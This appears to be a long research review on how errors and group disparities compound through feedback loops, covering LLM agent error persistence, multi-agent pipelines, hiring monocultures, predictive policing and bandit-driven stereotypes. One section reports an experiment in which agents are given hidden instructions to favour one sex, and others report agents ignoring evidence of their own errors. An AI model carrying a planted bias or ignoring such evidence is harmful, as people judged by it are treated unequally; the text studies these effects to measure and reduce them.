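Reasoning does not protect models in every setting. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven reasoning models failed attempts at the problem they were about to solve and told them to check each attempt first. One failed attempt in the context lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on ten hard competition problems from 65% to 41%. Across four sets of such problems, GPT-OSS-20B lost 27 to 38 percentage points, while GPT-5 lost at most 6. Warning the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. These results probably differ from those for the running total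 because a failed attempt gives the model a line of reasoning to follow again, rather than only a number. Consistent with this, the models' solutions to a number puzzle resembled the failed attempt more closely when they had seen it.

An error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number the entries in a ledger by adding one each time, and it made no mistakes in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one number in the model's record, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the correct count before each later message, it returned to the correct count within two steps, again in all 20. In the earlier recurrence, the loop gain was 1 without the reminder, which preserved the error, and close to 0 with it.

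### How often agents recover in practice

Data from realistic tasks can be used to estimate a loop gain for LLM agents. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 agent runs and had labels marking each step in the software engineering and computer use runs as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

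Write w(t) for the chance that step t is wrong, p for the error rate after a correct step and q for the rate after a wrong step. If only the previous step matters, then

w(t+1) = p·(1 − w(t)) + q·w(t) = p + (q − p)·w(t)

This is the recurrence from the first section, applied to an error rate instead of a disparity. The new error in each round is p, and the loop gain is q − p, which is 0.37 for software engineering and 0.53 for computer use. The share of wrong steps settles at p/(1 − (q − p)), which is 4.8% for software engineering and 11.2% for computer use.

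Suppose the benefits agent had the computer-use gain of 0.53 for both groups. Error rates of 1% and 2% after a correct step would grow to 2.1% and 4.2%, so the gap between the groups would roughly double while the ratio stayed at two. If the agent also recovered less well from errors on group B's claims, with a gain of 0.75, group B's error rate would reach 8%. A difference in recovery can therefore matter as much as a difference in first mistakes.

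The estimated gains are probably larger than the actual effect of one mistake. Difficult tasks produce more errors at both early and late steps, so errors would cluster in those tasks even if none caused another. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves, but only in an artificial task.

Feedback from outside the model seems to make the biggest difference to recovery from errors. The software agents in Rahman and colleagues' data overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. If an agent misreads a group's documents and no error message appears, its results are more likely to resemble those of the computer-use agents. They could be even worse, because the agent may also fail to notice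 its mistake.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found more encouraging results. Agents recovered unaided from 725 of 1,403 errors, often within a few steps. The study counted an error as recovered when the agent fixed it, whereas Rahman's group also required the agent to go on to solve the task. Recovery rates ranged from 46% to 66% on desktop tasks, depending on the model, and the rate was 33% on web tasks.

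Systems with several agents have more chances to catch an error, but they often miss those chances. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of such systems. The error behind the failure typically appeared in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against it turned up before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent caught an error.

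These studies show that an early mistake can last, and unequal error rates between groups do the most harm when mistakes last. None of the studies compares errors about different groups of people.

### Ratios that multiply across stages

Disparities can also build up when a person has to pass several stages in a row. US employment regulators use a four-fifths rule, which flags a selection process if one group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's. A process as a whole can fail this rule even if each stage meets it.

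In an invented example, 10,000 people from group A and 10,000 from group B apply for jobs. Half of group A's remaining applicants pass each stage, compared with 45% of group B's.

| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screen | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Skills test | 2,500 | 2,025 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Recorded interview | 1,250 | 911 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
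| Final interview | 625 | 410 | 0.9 | 0.656 |

The overall ratio is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and it falls below 0.8 at the third stage. Each stage would need a ratio of about 0.95 to keep the overall ratio above 0.8 through all four. The same calculation applies to the fifty-step benefit claim. At each step, group B's chance of avoiding an error is 99% of group A's, and after 22 steps its chance of completing the claim without an error is below four fifths of group A's.

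Multiplying the stage ratios always gives the overall ratio if the auditor measures each one among the people who reach that stage, but the ratio may not be 0.9 at every stage. The disadvantage grows only at stages where the ratio is below 1. If the skills test measures the same thing as the CV screen, it will reject few of the people who passed the screen, and its ratio will be close to 1. If the CV screen holds group B to a higher standard, the group B members who pass will be stronger on average, and their ratio at later stages may be above 1.

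An auditor can also miss a disparity by pooling decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers, all screened by one company's software. The researchers found no violation of the four-fifths rule when they pooled all the recommendations, because positions that favoured a group cancelled out positions that disfavoured it. When they checked each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a position where the software's recommendations broke the rule against their group.

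### Bias planted in a pipeline of agents

Organisations increasingly divide a decision among several LLM agents, which pass their conclusions to one another. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some of these agents are biased. The systems predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. Some agents received a hidden instruction to favour female or male students in borderline cases.

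The researchers compared three pipelines:

- In the simplest, a single agent made the prediction.
- The next added an agent that summarised patterns in the data for the predicting agent.
- The fullest also had a conventional statistical model, calibrated so that its probabilities match observed frequencies, and an agent acting as judge. When the statistical model and the predicting agent agreed, the system used the statistical model's probability. When they disagreed, the judge decided.

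Their measure, Favor Bias Strength, compares predicted failure rates with and without the hidden instruction. It adds the fall in the favoured group's rate to the rise in the other group's rate:

FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_o − b_o)

Here b is the failure rate without the instruction, r is the rate with it, f marks the favoured group and o the other. Suppose the system predicts that 30% of each group will fail, and an instruction favouring women changes this to 22% of women and 35% of men. The FBS is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. It equals the change in the demographic parity gap, so it leaves out any bias the system had before the instruction.

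In data on 395 mathematics students, biasing only the predicting agent in favour of women produced an average FBS of 0.205 across five models in the two-agent pipeline. The average was 0.054 in the fullest pipeline, which is the 74% reduction that Wu and colleagues report. Reductions for individual models ranged from 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84% for Gemini 3, with an average of 64%. The fullest pipeline also has a judge, which the two-agent pipeline lacks, so the statistical model may not account for all of the reduction.

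The protection was much weaker when every LLM agent had the hidden instruction. The average FBS fell only 30%, from 0.225 in the two-agent pipeline to 0.157 in the most complete one. Biased agents disagreed with the statistical model more often, which sent more cases to a judge that was also biased.

The paper's most striking claim is that bias in several agents has a joint effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. Its own results allow a check for the fullest pipeline with instructions favouring women:

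| Model | Sum of the three single-agent effects | Effect with all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The claim that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects holds clearly for Gemini 3, where the joint effect is almost twice the sum. For GPT-5.4 it is slightly larger than the sum, but the difference is within the margins of error. For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen it is smaller than the sum. In this test, biasing all three agents had a larger effect than biasing any one of them for all five models. In the two-agent pipeline, however, GPT-5.4 showed less bias with both agents affected (0.132) than with only the predicting agent affected (0.165).

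The experiment measures how planted bias travels through a pipeline, not how much bias ordinary agents already have. Each case passes through only once, so no disparity could grow from round to round.

### Collective bias among agents that are neutral alone

A group of agents can develop a preference that none of its members started with. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, 24 agents built on the same language model met in random pairs. Each agent chose a single letter as a name, and both gained points if their choices matched. Although each agent could see only its own last five encounters, the whole population settled on one name, within about 15 rounds for most models.

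When the researchers offered just two letters, Q and M, agents with no memory showed no significant preference for either. Yet populations tended to settle on one particular letter, more often than the half of the time expected if nothing else were involved. The researchers suggest that the preference comes from how agents react to their early encounters, which a test of agents with no memory cannot detect. For example, if a model is slightly more likely to switch after failing with one letter than with the other, each failed match pushes the population a little further in the same direction.

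"Bias" in this experiment means a preference between letters, not between groups of people. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarises a related study in which agents that shared a position on a polarising topic discussed it over several turns. Their views often shifted away from that position, frequently in a liberal direction. Standard tests of each model alone did not reveal this tendency. Agents can also form preferences about groups of people from a few early outcomes (covered in a later section), and stored memories can carry those preferences into later tasks.

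### Rejected by every employer

Errors can add up across agents even if the agents never communicate. If many employers use the same screening model, or different models with similar biases, a person rejected by one employer is more likely to be rejected by the others.

If each of k employers independently rejects an applicant with probability r, the chance that all of them do is r^k. At a rejection rate of 50%, ten applications reduce this chance to about 0.1%. If all the employers rely on identical judgements, it stays at 50% regardless of the number of applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) estimates that, with real screening software, applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The paper also examines data from an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications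 to 108 large US companies. In those data, assuming independent decisions accurately predicted how often applicants were rejected everywhere, which suggests that shared software is responsible for the difference between 10 and 25 applications.

Models from different companies can reject the same job candidate more often than chance would predict. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models from ten developers a job vacancy and two candidates and asked which one to call back. They varied one candidate's apparent race, gender and age. They tested each model after its initial training on text (the base model) and again after the further training that turns it into a usable assistant. Ten models choosing at random would all reject the same candidate about 0.1% of the time. All ten base models rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases, and all ten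 assistant versions did in 17.3%.

Most of this agreement probably reflects merit, because the further training made the models better at matching candidates' skills and education to the job. The training also made them about 3.6% less likely to call back older candidates, a shift seen in eight of the ten models. Among the finished models, the share of candidates whom every model rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age, and age accounted for most of that range. An employer who switched between these models would often get the same bias.

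*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that shared hiring algorithms need not increase the number of people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate whom the first firm rejects still has a chance at the second, because the person the first firm hired has left the pool. The paper also argues that a variety of algorithms can exclude members of a disadvantaged group in other ways.

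The objection is convincing about the total number of jobs but less so about screening. Software that recommends everyone above a fixed score does not move down the list when stronger candidates find work elsewhere, so the same people can fall below the line each time. Even when the total stays the same, it matters who the ten people are. Bad luck in one round of applications does little to predict the next if employers' judgements vary, but shared judgements can lead to the same people being rejected repeatedly. If the models mark down older applicants, more of those people will be old. Employers also never find out how well the people they all rejected would have done the job.

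## Learning only from the cases an agent acts on

Selective feedback, which prevents a lender from learning whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, also affects employers and police. An employer sees the work only of the people it hires, and a patrol discovers crimes only on the streets it visits. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that university admissions and predictions of reoffending have the same problem. They analyse it mathematically for patrols, and most of the evidence about selective feedback also comes from policing.

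### Why more of the same data does not help

Selective feedback corrects mistakes about the cases an agent acts on, but not mistakes that stop it from acting. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. Its model predicts 90% for group A and 70% for group B, but the true figure is 85% for both. The lender makes loans to group A, sees 15% of them default and lowers its estimate to 85%. It makes no loans to group B, so it sees no repayments that could raise the 70% estimate. Another 10,000 loans to group A would make the estimate for that group very precise without changing the estimate for group B. A few loans to group B would expose the mistake, which is the idea behind exploration (covered in the next section).

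Unlike a lender, which knows whom it refused, a police force has no list of the crimes it missed. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 crimes a month, and police record half of them in the first, where they patrol often, and a tenth in the second. One month of records contains 50 crimes from the first neighbourhood and 10 from the second, and ten years of records contain 6,000 and 1,200. The longer record gives a more precise estimate of the ratio, but the estimate is still five to one even though both neighbourhoods have the same number of crimes.

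### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested what prediction software does with records like these. To estimate drug crime without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the demographics of Oakland, California. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests clustered in two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

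Lum and Isaac then applied the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of predictive policing software, to Oakland's drug crime records. The algorithm borrows from earthquake models, in which each shock makes further shocks nearby more likely. The predicted crime rate in area r on day t is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over its earlier recorded crimes, which happened at times t_i. Each sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly that effect fades. The formula doesn't include race or the number of police present. An extra record raises the prediction whether it came from more crime or more patrols.

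The algorithm would have directed extra patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate for White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. In this first test, patrols had no effect on the data, so the disparity came entirely from the historical records. In the second test, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and fed the additional crimes back into it. The gap between the predicted rate in the targeted places and the rate elsewhere then kept growing. Because the 20% was an assumption, the test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is.

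PredPol objected that it did not use drug offences or arrests in its predictions. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that the Oakland data included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because a health survey provides an independent measure of it, and neighbourhood-level measures of this kind hardly exist for other offences. Another objection was that the estimate assumed people use drugs at home, which is not always true. Lum answered that most drug use takes place indoors, and that the loop would arise even if the estimates were wrong. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that later analysed PredPol's output, noted that the Oakland study used none of the predictions the company had supplied to police. The study is good evidence of how this kind of algorithm treats unrepresentative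 records, but weak evidence of what PredPol's customers experienced.

### Two areas and an urn

To find out why the loop occurs, Ensign's group reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. In their model, an urn holds one red ball for every recorded crime in area A and one black ball for every recorded crime in area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The share of red balls, x, is therefore both the estimate of area A's share of crime and the chance that the next patrol goes to area A.

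Suppose first that the areas are identical, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either. Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged, so we can ignore them. On a day with a discovery, the new ball is red with probability x. If the urn holds N balls, xN of them are red, and the expected share of red after the addition is

x·(xN + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − x)·xN/(N + 1) = x

On average, the share stays wherever it is. Nothing pulls it toward 50%, the correct value. Each new ball also changes the share less than the one before, because the urn is fuller, so the share eventually settles. Where it settles is random. If the urn starts with n_A red and n_B black balls, the final share is a draw from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

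x^(n_A − 1)·(1 − x)^(n_B − 1)

With one ball of each colour, this density is flat and every final share is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one of two identical areas ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 6 red and 4 black balls, the final share of red balls averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 600 and 400, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only 1.5 points. A long historical record makes the result less random by keeping it near the historical ratio, even if that ratio is wrong. In the recurrence from the first section, the expected gap between the two areas has a loop gain of exactly 1 and no new disparity is added in each round, so the expected gap stays at its initial value.

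Now let the officer find a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. The chance that the next new ball is red becomes

xλ_A/(xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

where λ_A and λ_B are the two crime rates. Starting from an even urn, this is 0.10/0.21, or 47.6%, which is area A's correct share of crime. The trouble begins when the urn reaches that share. At x = 47.6%, the next ball is red with a probability of only 45.2%, because the difference in crime now counts twice: the officer finds more crime per visit in area B and also visits it more often. For every x between 0 and 1, the next ball is less likely to be red than x, so the share keeps drifting down. Ensign and colleagues show that it ends at zero. A difference of one percentage point in crime eventually sends every patrol to area B.

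The theorem does not specify how long "eventually" is, and it can be a very long time. On the average path, the number of red balls grows as the 10/11th power of the number of black ones. If an urn started with 50 of each, it would have about 26,700 red balls when it reached 50,000 black ones, so area A would still receive 35% of the patrols. An officer making one visit a day would need about 2,000 years to find that many crimes, and a force making 100 visits a day would need about 20.

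This happens faster when the difference in crime is larger. It also happens faster when the system uses only recent records, because a smaller urn changes more quickly. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions, using the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. The estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, the urn converged on sending all patrols to the busier area, which should have received 56.7% of them.

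### What reports from residents change

Police records also include crimes that residents report. These reports come from both areas wherever the patrol goes, so they should steady the estimate. Suppose residents report crimes at the true rate, and a reported crime has the same weight as one that the officer discovers. Leaving out the common weight, the expected additions each day are

area A: xλ_A + λ_A

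area B: (1 − x)λ_B + λ_B

The first term in each line comes from the patrol and the second from residents. The share of red balls stops moving when area A's part of the additions equals x:

x = (xλ_A + λ_A)/(xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B + λ_A + λ_B)

With the Oakland rates of 3.69 for area A and 2.82 for area B, this simplifies to 0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is 0.599, so area A, the busier one, ends up with 59.9% of patrols when 56.7% would be correct. Residents' reports reduce the error from 43 percentage points to about 3.

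The remaining error depends on how much of the record comes from police discoveries, which is about a third in this calculation. The real share is often much lower. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6%. If discoveries made up 6% of the records in the Oakland calculation, the busier area would settle at 57.1%, which is almost correct. The runaway loop is therefore mainly a danger with offences that police find themselves, such as drug possession. If victims everywhere are equally willing to call the police, it matters much less for burglary, which victims usually report.

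### Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas

Ensign's group proposes a repair that adds one step. When the officer finds a crime, they draw a second ball from the urn and record the crime only if that ball is the other colour. If area A receives 60% of patrols, the officer discards 60% of the crimes found there.

The chance that a day adds a ball is then

area A: x·λ_A·(1 − x)

area B: (1 − x)·λ_B·x

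Both expressions contain x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the current share is. The old balls become a smaller part of the urn over time, and the share moves toward the true ratio.

An urn with 60 red and 40 black balls illustrates the difference. The table shows the urn over 1,000 days, with the patrol shares held at 60% and 40% for simplicity.

| | Area A | Area B |
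|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Share of discoveries discarded | 60% | 40% |
| Discovered, if both rates are 10% | 60 | 40 |
| Kept | 24 | 24 |
| Discovered, if the rates are 10% and 11% | 60 | 44 |
| Kept | 24 | 26.4 |

Two identical areas add 60 and 40 records without the repair, and the original imbalance persists. The repair reduces these additions to 24 each, which moves the urn toward an even split. When the crime rates differ, the remaining records have the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

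Inverse-probability weighting is closely related to this method. It counts each record as 1 divided by the chance of collecting it. In the case of equal rates, area A's 60 discoveries count as 60/0.6 = 100 and area B's 40 count as 40/0.4 = 100. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, does this for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be in the sample. Weighting uses all 100 records, whereas the repair discards 52. Neither method can correct for an area that police never visit, because it has no records. If police visit an area on one day in a hundred, a single discovery there counts as 100 and the weighted estimate becomes very unstable.

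The repair changes only the records that go into the software, so a police force could use it without altering the software. Ensign and colleagues tried this with PredPol's algorithm, again choosing between two areas of Oakland. Each day the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the simulation sent police to one area with a probability proportional to its predicted rate. They ran the simulation 300 times, each time for a simulated year. The unmodified algorithm's predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct rates. With the repair, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct rates. One pair of areas was a severe test because the busiest area had 609 historical incidents and the other had 7, while their estimated rates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 a day. The results were similar when the data included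 residents' reports and the repair applied only to the officers' discoveries.

All of this assumes that recorded crime tracks true crime. The repair corrects for how often police visit an area, but not for what they record there. If two areas have equal crime but officers are twice as likely to record an offence in area A, the repaired urn will settle at two thirds for area A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work without this assumption.

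### When victims report at different rates

Developers of policing software have argued that the urn doesn't describe their data, because their products use crimes that victims report. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examined whether using victim reports makes the predictions fair. It used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which recorded how many residents of each district had been victims of crime and how many of those victims had told the police. The share of victims who reported ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

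They simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, removed the unreported crimes and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose the 50 square kilometres with the highest predicted crime. In the district of Usaquén, which had the city's highest victimisation rate and lowest reporting rate, the model predicted only 20% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted 126%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it for a patrol.

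This simulation includes no patrols, so it has no feedback loop. Unequal reporting acts as the term b in the recurrence, a disparity that each round of data adds again, so removing a feedback loop would not remove it. The harm also differs from that in the Oakland study, which raised the possibility of too many police in some neighbourhoods. Residents of Usaquén would instead get too little protection from crimes they suffer.

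Akpinar and colleagues tested an obvious correction, dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares within a district. The correction multiplies the predictions for every square in a district by the same factor, but the number of unreported crimes varies by chance from square to square. A full correction would need a separate survey in hundreds of small areas.

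Police records alone cannot supply the missing rates. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a method that compares an area's reporting profile with those of similar areas and flags unusual ones. The paper states that an unusual profile is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records. Guessing the rates from demographics is also risky, because reporting is not always lowest in Black communities. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25 to 33% for other racial pairings.

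### What happened when police used the software

Los Angeles police began exploring predictive systems in 2008, and almost sixty US cities were using PredPol by 2015. The number of forces using such software in late 2026 is unclear. She and colleagues put it at over 70% of agencies, but that figure seems to come from a survey of ordinary crime maps from the early 2000s. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), the most recent account of a particular city, reports that Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since about 2018.

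The only randomised evidence on arrests by ethnicity comes from Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, but officers did not know which had chosen them. The algorithm used reported burglaries and vehicle crimes, so arrests did not feed back into it.

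Black, Latino and White people made up similar shares of the arrests on both kinds of day, and the total number of arrests in each division hardly changed. Inside the boxes, however, arrests rose sharply when the algorithm had chosen them:

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
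| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase in arrests to the algorithm's greater accuracy, since its boxes contained more crime and arrests per crime were the same or lower. The ethnic shares of arrests inside the boxes did not differ significantly either. But similar shares of a larger total still mean more arrests for the people in those places. In Southwest, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of White people stayed at 6.

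The trial is good evidence that this algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than analysts' choices did. Both methods were used to target patrols, and there was no condition without targeting, so the trial cannot show whether both were biased. It also provides little evidence about feedback, because the method changed at random from day to day. Crimes recorded under both methods went into the same history, so any slow drift would have affected both. The trial also does not cover stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest. Akpinar and colleagues note that its authors had ties to PredPol.

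*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compares boxes on a map that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not told to patrol. The study covers an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019, its police added two types of burglary to the crimes that the PredPol software used, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to anyone, and Jabri used these as the comparison.

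Serious property and violent crime fell by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, against an average of 9.3. The urn model leaves out this effect because its officer only adds records. A patrol that deters burglars also prevents future records in the area, which lowers the prediction for that area, so patrols can weaken the feedback loop for crimes like these.

Other records moved in the opposite direction. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, more than the average of 0.5, possibly because residents are more willing to call when police are nearby. PredPol's data included these calls, so the increase would have raised later predictions for the same places. Recorded traffic incidents probably rose too, though the evidence is weaker and PredPol did not use them. Whether a loop amplifies or damps bias therefore depends on which crimes are in its data.

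Jabri also found a wider racial disparity in some arrests. In the boxes and the areas around them, patrols reduced arrests for serious violent crime among White people but not among Black people. In the boxes alone, arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise. These findings are consistent with the Los Angeles trial, because even if an algorithm is no worse than an analyst at choosing places, concentrating police in the places either one chooses can affect Black and White residents differently. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the results measure the effect of telling them to patrol a box.

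A Pittsburgh trial described by Akpinar and colleagues suggests that patrols don't always produce many new records. Officers made four arrests in 20,000 patrols, and serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-term ones.

### Software compared with older methods

Field studies have lasted only months, so simulations are still the main way to compare methods over time. Semsar's group simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore from January 2019, using the city's crime records. They compared PredPol with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. If k officers were in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting a crime there was 1 − 0.5^k, which is 50% for one officer, 75% for two and 88% for three. Each extra officer therefore detects fewer additional crimes than the one before, which weakens the loop.

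They tested eight combinations of crime type, number of officers and use of residents' reports. PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of them, averaged over the 300 days. In five, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in their average share of police. But its distribution of police relative to crime became more unequal across neighbourhoods in all eight. This also happened in six combinations with a hot-spot method that used one month of data, and in three with a version that used a year. PredPol started out fairer but got worse faster, so a short evaluation would favour it more than a long one.

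The direction of the racial gap depended on the data. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted toward Black neighbourhoods. When it used all recorded crimes, they shifted toward White neighbourhoods in most of the combinations. The Oakland result therefore may not hold in every city. The simulation does not establish that White neighbourhoods in Baltimore would get more police than their true level of crime justifies, because it treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred. Semsar and colleagues also gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and left out deterrence, the two factors that mattered most in Bogotá and in Jabri's study.

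Selective feedback can mislead people too. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft by González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment with 182 captains of Colombia's national police, a rank that often assigns patrols. The captains saw how many crimes residents had reported in two fictional neighbourhoods and could look up the reporting rates. They earned money for choosing the neighbourhood with more crime. For example, 120 reports at a rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50% imply 200. The captains chose correctly in 77% of cases where the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but in only 41% of cases where it did not. More than a third did not look at the reporting rates, though doing so was free.

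When choosing a place raised its reporting rate in the next round, 37% of captains repeatedly overestimated crime in the same places. González and colleagues then gave the captains advice from an algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates. On average, the advice did not improve their predictions. Captains who already adjusted for reporting rates followed the advice, while those who needed it overrode it.

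## How agents form group biases from a few early outcomes

Exploration means choosing an option to learn about it, while exploitation means choosing whatever has worked best so far. In the earlier lending example, the few loans that would expose the lender's mistake about group B are exploration. Each one can improve later decisions but risks a loss now, so an agent has a reason to keep exploration short. If it stops too soon, a few chance outcomes can determine how it treats a whole group, even when the groups are identical and the agent starts with no data about any of them.

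### How one early outcome affects later choices

Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) used it in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* to study where stereotypes come from. In their version, an agent repeatedly chooses a helper from one of four groups. Members of every group help 90% of the time, but the agent doesn't know this.

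An agent that never explores can stop sampling a group after a single failure. Suppose it chooses among four groups of helpers, each of which succeeds 90% of the time. It estimates each group's success rate as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), so every estimate starts at 1/2, and it always chooses the group with the highest estimate. If it begins with group A, there is a 10% chance that the first helper fails, which lowers the estimate for A to 1/3. The agent then tries group B, probably succeeds, and raises its estimate for B to 2/3. It will not return to A until the estimates for all three other groups have fallen to 1/3, which is very unlikely given their success rates. If the first helper had succeeded, the agent would have had no reason to try the other three groups.

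Bai and colleagues studied a better strategy, Thompson sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each group's success rate. The distribution starts wide and narrows as the agent collects more records on that group. Each round, the agent draws one random value from each distribution and chooses the group with the highest value, so a group with few records can still be chosen.

Early results have a strong effect even so. Before any results, the distributions are flat and each group has a 25% chance of selection. After one success, the density for group A is 2x. The other three draws all fall below x with probability x³, so the chance that the agent chooses A again is

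∫ 2x·x³ dx = 2/5

with the integral running from 0 to 1. After n successes and no failures, the chance is (n + 1)/(n + 4). After one failure, the density is 2(1 − x) and the chance is 1/10. The table assumes that the agent has not yet tried the other groups.

| Record of group A | Estimated success rate | Chance of choosing A next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| 1 success | 67% | 40% |
| 2 successes | 75% | 50% |
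| 10 successes | 92% | 79% |
| 1 failure | 33% | 10% |
| 2 failures | 25% | 5% |

In simulated games of 40 rounds, Bai and colleagues found that Thompson sampling tended to settle on one group and underestimate the others. When they set the true rates at 10, 30, 50 and 90%, the same strategy found the best group and estimated most of the rates well. The strategy is good at finding someone who will help, but it isn't rewarded for checking whether the neglected groups would help just as often. They also computed the best possible strategy for a game of fixed length, and it gave similar results.

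### Experiments with people

People behave much like the simulated agents. Bai and colleagues had 399 online participants play the game in a fictional city whose residents belonged to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each success earned one cent. For the main comparison, 100 participants played a version in which every group helped 90% of the time. Some chose their own helpers, and they picked their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite 5 times. The others met ten people from each group in random order.

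Afterwards, participants estimated how often each group would help. Among participants who chose whom to meet, estimates ran from 86% for the group they rated best to 42% for the one they rated worst, a gap of 44 points. Among those who met people at random, the gap was 17 points. Ranking any four noisy estimates from highest to lowest produces some gap, and the random condition shows how large a gap to expect from ranking alone.

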